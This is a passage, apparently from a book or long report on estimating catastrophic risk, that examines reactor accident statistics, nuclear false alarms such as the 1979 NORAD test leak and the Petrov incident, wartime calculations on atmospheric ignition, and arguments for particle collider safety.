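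Risk assessment has been better at finding weak points than at producing a believable estimate of total risk. Before WASH-1400, designers worried most about the rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk. Bartel writes that an expert review in 1978 praised the report's methods but criticised it for understating its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped in a small leak of the kind that WASH-1400 had singled out, and part of the core melted.

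### How much of the damage came from Fukushima?

Wheatley and colleagues compared accidents by their cost. They included any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility, from uranium mines to power plants, that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in property damage. The cost covers destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus $6M for each death, all in 2013 dollars. The official severity scale is less useful for this comparison because it stops at 7, the level of both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

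Fukushima cost $166bn by this measure, Chernobyl $32bn, and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan $15.5bn. Together they account for about three-quarters of all the recorded damage. Preventing all 173 accidents other than Fukushima would have avoided less than half of the damage.

For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20M, the tail exponent is about 0.55, close to the fire insurer's. The expected loss again depends mostly on the worst possible accident, and we can't determine how costly that would be from the accidents so far. The average yearly loss worldwide is about $1.5bn if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5bn if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly as Fukushima. If it is a hundred times as costly, the two models that Wheatley and colleagues use give $11bn and $20bn.

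### Did the fixes miss the largest accidents?

After Three Mile Island, the industry introduced full-scale control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and risk models for individual plants. The median loss among accidents above $20M fell from $283M before 1980 to $77M afterwards. Accidents also became rarer, and since Chernobyl the rate has stayed at roughly two or three per 1,000 reactor-years. But the tail of the loss distribution grew heavier, meaning that extreme losses became more likely relative to moderate ones. Wheatley and colleagues raise the possibility that better control suppresses small failures but leads to larger ones.

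This looks like Wentworth's insurer, which prevents the common fires and remains exposed to the largest, but the list of the most expensive accidents shows something less simple. Twelve accidents on it cost between $1.3bn and $10bn, and 11 of those happened before 1980, when far fewer reactors were running. The later fixes therefore seem to have prevented many large accidents as well as small ones. (The comparison is rough, since several of the early accidents happened at weapons and fuel plants instead of power stations.)

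The evidence for the heavier tail comes mainly from Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga. Most of the world's reactor-years have also come since 1980, which gave very rare accidents more chances to happen. The three accidents show that decades of fixes hadn't made the worst accidents rare enough to stop them dominating the total, but three are too few to show that safety measures made such accidents more likely.

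An earlier paper, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012), analyzed 99 accidents and found no significant change in the tail. The exponent stayed near 0.7 while the number of accidents per year rose and fell. Sornette and his colleagues interpret this to mean that the industry became better at preventing accidents from starting, but not at stopping them from growing.

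In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues forecast an even chance of a loss at least as large as the $2.8bn loss at Three Mile Island within ten years, and of another Fukushima within 50 years. They used the highest of their accident rates and the heavier of their two tails for the distribution of losses. With the lowest rate and the lighter tail, an even chance of another Fukushima would take about 128 years.

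The ten years ended in April 2025 without a meltdown. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, since a quiet decade had a 50% chance if the forecast was right and a 71% chance if the true rate was half as high. The forecast was also about financial damage, which in the database includes lost production. By that standard, France may already have had such a loss in 2022, when the utility EDF shut down reactors to inspect and repair cracked pipes and lost far more than $2.8bn worth of output.

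### Predictions against the record

Sornette and colleagues compared nuclear risk assessments with the accident record. For existing reactors, the assessments usually predicted one core damage accident every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. Even at the higher rate, only about one should have occurred in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation so far. There had been three, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. Accidents costing more than $1bn were about 100 times as frequent as the standard risk curves implied. They warned that their database was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

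The number of meltdowns does less damage to the predictions than it may seem. At one in 10,000, the expected number over 15,000 reactor-years is 1.5, and the chance of three or more accidents is 19%. At one in 100,000, that chance is only about one in 2,000. The record therefore rules out the optimistic figure as an average for the reactors that have actually run, but it is compatible with the pessimistic one. (Fukushima counts once here because its meltdowns had a common cause.)

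Raju draws a harsher conclusion from a longer list of eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years. Manufacturers claim core damage frequencies below one in a million for their new designs, and Raju finds such figures almost impossible to reconcile with the record, even if safety has improved steadily. None of the accidents involved those new designs, so a sudden improvement remains possible, but the argument does show that the manufacturers' figures rest on calculation alone.

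Specialists reply that the problem is the scope of the assessments, not the method. Most assessments left out some dangers, and many covered only normal operation or faults inside the plant, as TEPCO's calculation did. This is a fair defence of the method, but a figure that leaves out tsunamis shouldn't reassure anyone who lives near a reactor on the coast.

The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) raises a different objection to accident statistics, which is that a worldwide average treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Recent estimates for American plants range from 4 to 100 accidents per million reactor-years, and owners have changed their plants in response to both accidents and risk assessments. There are also too few accidents to measure the rate well. With one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years,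 the American rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 800 per million reactor-years.

Siu and colleagues are right that a worldwide average is little help in deciding which pump to replace. But the public also wants to know how likely the next meltdown is. Adding up the plant estimates gives about a 0.5% chance of a meltdown somewhere in the United States each year, or 5% over a decade if nothing changes. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their models when the models differ greatly from the statistics.

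### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Engineers can get more evidence from precursors, which are events that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong. For example, the tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the operators managed to prevent core damage.

Analysts use a risk model to estimate how likely each precursor was to end in core damage. An event with a one-in-1,000 chance counts as a thousandth of an accident. They add up these fractions and divide by the number of reactor-years to get the core damage frequency. Wheatley and colleagues used this method in 2018 and found that the American frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. The recent figure is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which agrees with the plants' own assessments.

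This is good evidence that engineers can learn about large failures from small ones, but it isn't independent evidence, because the fractions come from the same kind of risk model that the method is meant to check. The models are also incomplete. Between 2000 and 2010, 30% of the significant American precursors followed paths that the NRC's models didn't contain. Extreme events such as a record tsunami may have no precursors to count.

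### Stopping a small accident from growing

Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model of why a few accidents become so large. An accident starts with a small amount of damage, and at each step it continues with probability β or stops. Each step adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. The chance of lasting at least n steps is β^n, while the damage grows roughly as Λ^n. If Λ is above 1, the losses therefore follow a power law with a tail exponent of |ln β|/ln Λ.

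Fitting the model to the risk assessments gives β = 0.90, Λ = 1.05 and an exponent of about 2.2. Fitting it to the actual losses gives β = 0.95, Λ = 1.10 and an exponent of about 0.54. Sornette and colleagues describe the gap in β as an underestimate of just 5%, but the higher β halves the chance of stopping at each step, from 10% to 5%. Between the first fit and the second, the chance of reaching the fiftieth step rises from one in 194 to one in 13, and the damage added at that step rises from about 11 times the initial amount to 117 times.

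No reactor has 50 separate barriers, so the cascade model describes the pattern of losses better than it describes any real accident. But it shows how large and small accidents, unlike Wentworth's fires, could begin the same way and differ only in where they stop. If the model is right, a measure that makes every accident more likely to stop early will reduce the largest losses most.

Wheatley and colleagues found in 2015 that the four largest radiation releases were bigger than the pattern of smaller ones would predict. They call such outliers "dragon kings", which may arise when an accident passes a threshold and runs out of control. But the sample has only 15 releases, and Three Mile Island ranks above Fukushima on their measure even though Three Mile Island gave the public no significant dose.

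Nuclear engineers use layers of protection, known as defence in depth, to stop accidents from growing. They first try to keep the reactor within normal operation, and then to control any departure from it. Emergency systems deal with the accidents that designers foresaw. If those systems fail, the operators try to limit the damage and keep the radioactive material inside the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor. The last layer is the emergency response outside the plant, including evacuation. It has to work after every other layer has failed, and people may have to leave on roads damaged by an earthquake. The 1978 review found that WASH-1400 had been too optimistic about this response.

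Safety layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. At Three Mile Island, the core partly melted, but the remaining layers largely protected the public. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled several layers at once. Designers have since worked on reactors that can shed their heat for long periods without grid or generator power, which would remove the shared weakness instead of adding another backup that needs power.

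### Who pays for the largest accident?

Insurers protect themselves from a loss of unknown size by capping the payout. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's total liability for one accident to roughly $16bn, and Congress would have to decide how to cover anything beyond that. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥23.4 trillion (about $160bn), ten times the American limit.

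A liability cap limits what the insurer and the plant owner pay, but the damage can exceed the cap. The state and the victims bear the rest, which weakens the owner's incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Wheatley and colleagues suggest making operators post a bond against accident costs. This could improve the incentive, but no single operator could easily post a bond large enough to cover another Fukushima.

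The average cost is much less alarming than the worst case. In their 2018 paper, Wheatley and colleagues assume one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, at an average cost to society of $100 billion. This comes to $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the harm they attribute to fossil fuels. Coal is a leading source of fine-particle air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year without any single event on the scale of Fukushima. A country that replaced its reactors with coal to avoid one very large loss could suffer more harm in total.

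### A disaster that leaves others able to recover

Fukushima cost the equivalent of about 4% of Japan's 2023 economic output. This was far more than TEPCO could pay without help from the state, but the country could absorb it and continue the clean-up over decades. Other countries kept their reactors running and could check whether their own plants would survive a long loss of power.

A much worse accident is possible. Wheatley and colleagues consider one that makes New York or Zurich uninhabitable, with losses of up to tens of trillions of dollars. A loss that large would exceed many years of Swiss national output. No Swiss insurer or government could cover it, and it might ruin Switzerland as a state. Even then, most of humanity would be unharmed and could decide whether to rebuild its reactors differently or give them up.

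## False alarms of nuclear attack: minor faults with vast possible consequences

A nuclear war could kill billions of people, and it could start with a smaller fault than those that melted reactors. Since the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have built networks of radars, satellites and computers to warn of a missile attack. These networks have corner cases, like any complicated machine. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Such a fault does no damage by itself, but somebody might launch real missiles in response.

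### A test mistaken for an attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a mass attack by Soviet missiles. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as having the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

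The attack was a simulation for testing software, and its data had leaked into the live warning system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In a memo that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had conclusively judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive,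 and a submarine-launched one could have taken much less.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he also had far better access to the facts than Kimball did.

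Brown also assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980. First a radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Staff were watching both tests closely and recognised the errors at once. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

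### A 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, as US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

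In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the false alarm of June 3, 1980. At 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27, SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but at 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

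The Pentagon's duty officer opened a conference call at 2:39 and ten minutes later raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the call that would bring in the president. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false reading. Real land-based missiles would have landed by then.

This was probably also the night when a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 3, which fits both the hour and the number on SAC's display.

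According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed between command posts. The senators describe the Threat Assessment Conference as a way to close the incident. Podvig finds this description too generous, since NORAD had already assessed the data as false.

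On June 6 NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their bombers again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little if the human follows a checklist with no instructions for what to do when nobody trusts the display. The problem could be worse if the display came from an AI system that NORAD did not fully understand.

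NORAD changed the format of its line checks and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer at a Soviet satellite command centre reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had the crew check the equipment, and they found no malfunction.

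But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he decided it was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

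Podvig thinks that popular accounts, which credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, exaggerate the danger. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and three higher command centres could assess it. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

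This is a strong argument about Soviet procedure but weaker evidence of what frightened leaders would have done, because the surviving record consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Soviet officers also knew that their equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. Podvig counts this distrust among the things that kept false alarms from escalating. If so, removing most false alarms may make officers readier to believe the next one, much as Wentworth's fire insurer lost its warning signs by preventing medium-sized fires.

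### Are accidents in such systems inevitable?

Sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, where one failure can affect another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, where effects spread so fast that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact.

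High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other dangerous operations that had very few accidents. They attributed the low accident rate to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and workers on the spot who had the authority to act.

Political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear command in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls, some of which the safeguards had helped to cause. These counted against high-reliability theory, which had appeared to have the advantage because the United States had gone decades without an accidental nuclear war and its forces had strict discipline and many backups.

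One safeguard was a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber that circled near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If one of its bombs had exploded, or if the plane had hit the radar, it could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that the military had trouble learning from false alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba because a satellite came over the horizon while a test tape was running. In 1979, test data caused another false alarm. Officials tended to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator, which protected the organisation from harder questions about its design. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better than the Berkeley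 group's did. La Porte replied that the group had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents.

The three alarms support Perrow's account of how trouble starts, since nobody had planned for a line check to turn into an attack warning. They also support the high-reliability theorists' account of how it stops, because in each case people checked the alarm against a second source of information and were willing to doubt the computer. The consequences of a false alarm depend largely on how tightly the warning system is coupled to the weapons. SAC's crews started their engines within minutes of a false reading, but an attack would still have required many human decisions.

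### What near misses can prove

From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none reached the level that includes the president.

Brown took the 1979 alarm as evidence that the system corrected its own errors. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, saw "complacency" in how officials handled such alarms. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, while GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The last two judgements are compatible, because a premature reaction by bomber crews is still far from a war.

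The absence of accidental war is only limited evidence that the risk is low. About 66 years have passed since the moon set off the alarm in Greenland. If the chance of accidental war were 1% a year, the world would still have had a 52% chance of getting through those years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 94%. The record therefore can't distinguish between the two rates, but over the next century a 1% rate gives a 63% chance of war and a 0.1% rate about 10%. With 95% confidence, 66 years without accidental war rule out only a constant rate above about 4.4% a year.

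Near misses could narrow the range, as precursors do for reactors. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried this in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), using fault trees to combine the rate of false alarms with the chance that each would pass successive checks and lead to a launch. Their estimates centred on roughly 1% a year but spanned more than a factor of 100. Records of warning conferences help to estimate the rate of alarms, but the chance that a leader would believe one and launch must be estimated largely by judgement, because no leader is known to have faced that decision.

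Experts can disagree completely about how close a false alarm came to causing nuclear war. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Journalist David Hoffman wrote that the minutes that followed may have been among the most dangerous of the nuclear age, while Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian Defence Ministry institute, saw no danger at all (Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes both).

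The known alarms are also a poor sample of the conditions that matter most. Petrov doubted the computer partly because a surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year. During a war or an acute crisis, officers at every level would lose that reason for doubt at once, much as the tsunami at Fukushima disabled the backup generators together. Sagan made a similar point about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which could have led to a more dangerous response if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation.

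### Could a nuclear war be existential?

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill tens of millions of people or more through blast, fire and radiation. Whether it could threaten humanity as a whole depends mainly on nuclear winter. According to this theory, soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight for years, causing temperatures to fall and harvests to fail.

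Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. They assumed that fires from the war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere.

The main dispute is over the amount of soot. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little effect on the climate. Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated fire burned in a suburban area with too little fuel to represent a dense city.

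In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies traced the effects of nuclear war from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to food supplies. They found large gaps in the evidence for these steps and called for better data and models. Nobody can test the whole sequence, and small differences in how much burns and how high the smoke rises can determine whether the world has a poor harvest or a famine.

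Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, and in Xia and colleagues' simulations some countries, including Australia, could still feed themselves. Extinction therefore looks unlikely as a direct result. By the definition used here, the war would be existential only if the survivors could never recover most of humanity's potential, and no precedent exists for estimating the chance of that. Either way, the war would be far worse than any reactor accident, and no insurer or unharmed neighbour could pay for the recovery.

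### Breaking the chain between alarm and launch

Engineers fixed each of the American faults, and every fix was worthwhile. But GAO conceded that no system could "cover all exceptions". Governments have therefore also tried to keep a false alarm from leading to a launch, using several layers of protection, as at a nuclear plant.

One layer of protection is to use sensors that work on different principles. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself, so sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not affect a radar. This works only if the people who receive a warning check both sources, which SAC's instructions did not require before June 1980. Checking both also takes time, because radars detect land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites do.

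A country can gain more time to check an alarm by building forces that survive an attack. The Soviet Union hardened its missile silos and dispersed its mobile launchers. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 American targets. A government that trusts such an estimate can wait for proof of an attack, but one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has only minutes to decide whether to launch them. Brzezinski believed the American president would have three to seven minutes.

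Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020, and a 2024 revision extended this to warnings of a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain, and that Russia's basic procedures have changed little.

Hotlines and advance notice of launches give officers another way to check a warning. In March 1980 a Soviet missile test led to a Threat Assessment Conference because the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when trackers placed the impact in the Soviet Far East. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce such launches beforehand. Notice helps only if it reaches the right people, and Norway's announcement of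 its 1995 rocket launch probably never reached the Russian radar operators.

The most direct measure is to take missiles off alert, for example by storing warheads separately, so that nobody can launch them within minutes. A false alarm would then end long before the weapons were ready. Opponents reply that in a crisis both sides might rush to rearm, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The danger would shift from a faulty display in peacetime to this race, which would still leave leaders hours or days to talk.

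Arms control treaties have mostly limited how many weapons countries have rather than how quickly they can launch them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads but did not require either to take missiles off alert. Its inspections and data exchanges, which had stopped by 2023, helped each side know what the other had. With less information about the other side's normal activity, officers have less evidence for judging whether a warning is false.

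## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: estimating a risk with no failures to count

Researchers who study accidental nuclear war can count false alarms. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no comparable record when they asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. The first such fire would kill everyone, and no smaller disaster would come before it as a warning. They had to rely on calculation, as did the physicists who later asked whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

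### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough to start fusion, and the fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to continue it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe meanwhile worked out that the reaction was extremely unlikely, as he recalled to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

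Teller later studied the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and they set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The region gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly through radiation that electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the region hot.

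Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the more dangerous value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.

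The safety factor is only 1.6, but it applies under conditions that no bomb could come close to producing. Fusion products travel about 57 metres through air, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with at least that radius. This would take the energy from fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of material, and at most 1% of a bomb's energy would heat the air in this way. The bomb in the 1945 Trinity test fissioned about a kilogram of plutonium, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

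Bethe (1946) added a comparison with the stars. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about 1 million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the sun, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take millions of years to use up the carbon, which is at least 10^14 times slower than an explosion. Stars also contain plenty of the elements found in air and water. If those elements burned easily at such temperatures, the stars would already have consumed them. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

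Konopinski and his colleagues admitted a remote chance that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Later work supports their view that the chance was remote. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. Michael Wiescher and Karlheinz Langanke recently reviewed the wartime reasoning and found it sound, according to Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024). But they say the wartime physicists overlooked a different effect, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14.

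### Where "three in a million" came from

Popular accounts often give the calculated risk as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Later writers turned this limit into an estimate, and Horgan's article misreports it as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

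No known calculation produced either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and nothing that could be used to derive one. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that ignition was "simply impossible" and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he said Compton had never seen the calculations. When Kent asked him in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

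Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, because he never publicly corrected Buck. This inference is reasonable but weak, since people leave many magazine articles uncorrected. At best, the number shows how much risk Compton thought acceptable in wartime, not how likely ignition was. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

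### A reaction that the experts left out

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses it as an example of a serious calculation that failed. Los Alamos had predicted between 4 and 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. The designers expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which produced much more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

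The designers were leading experts who understood the theory and knew the stakes were high. They erred because their model left out an important reaction, and Konopinski and his colleagues could not rule out a similar omission in their own work. An error by a factor of 2.5 would have more than cancelled a safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made almost no difference to a bomb that fell short by a factor of 100 million.

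The two calculations also had different aims. The Bravo team wanted the most likely yield, while the 1946 report deliberately exaggerated each danger, so Bravo is only a rough guide to how often a cautious calculation fails. After Bravo, weapon designers could include lithium-7 in their next calculation, but nobody could have corrected the ignition calculation after a failure.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

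Particle colliders accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in New York State, started up in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, in 2008. Critics feared that such machines could destroy the world in one of three ways:

- *Vacuum decay.* Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. A violent collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
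- *Strangelets.* These are hypothetical clumps of "strange matter", which contains a kind of quark absent from ordinary atoms. A negatively charged strangelet might pull in nuclei and convert them, until it had consumed the planet.
- *Black holes.* A collision might create a tiny black hole that settled inside the Earth and grew.

The usual reply is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon has survived these collisions for 4.5 billion years.

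The comparison with cosmic rays is inexact because a cosmic ray usually hits a stationary target. Whatever the collision creates keeps moving fast and may pass straight through the Moon. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the product may be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to account for this difference for strangelets by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to end up in new stars and destroy them. From the observed rate of exploding stars, they calculated that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year.

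*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) extended the comparison to much denser objects. As Ord and colleagues describe the argument, several physical theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and ordinary matter would slow it down. Cosmic rays would then already have left such black holes inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety.

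If both of these arguments failed, a neutral, stable black hole produced by a cosmic ray could fly through the Earth, but it would get stuck in a white dwarf or a neutron star. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with roughly the mass of the sun in a volume like the Earth's, and neutron stars are denser still. Giddings and Mangano calculated that any black hole able to consume the Earth within the Earth's natural lifetime would destroy these stars long before they reached the ages we observe. They concluded that black holes at the LHC posed no significant risk.

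### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Suppose that natural disasters of this kind destroyed 999 out of every 1,000 inhabited planets. Everyone who could ask about the danger would live on a surviving planet and see a perfect safety record, just as they would if such disasters never happened. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is biased because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that collider safety arguments had ignored this effect.

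Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before disaster struck their region. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the natural rate is no higher than about one in a billion per year. Other physicists had estimated that accelerators add less than a thousandth of the natural risk, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

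Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date is little help in estimating the risk of most of these disasters. If a disaster can happen only once a planet exists, planets that formed early and late face the same risk up to any given age, so a late date is no evidence of safety. The date does help estimate the risk of vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planets formed there.

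Evidence from distant stars largely avoids the selection effect. If black holes were destroying white dwarfs, people on Earth could survive to notice that old white dwarfs were missing. But vacuum decay would arrive at the speed of light, without warning, and leave no one to record it.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

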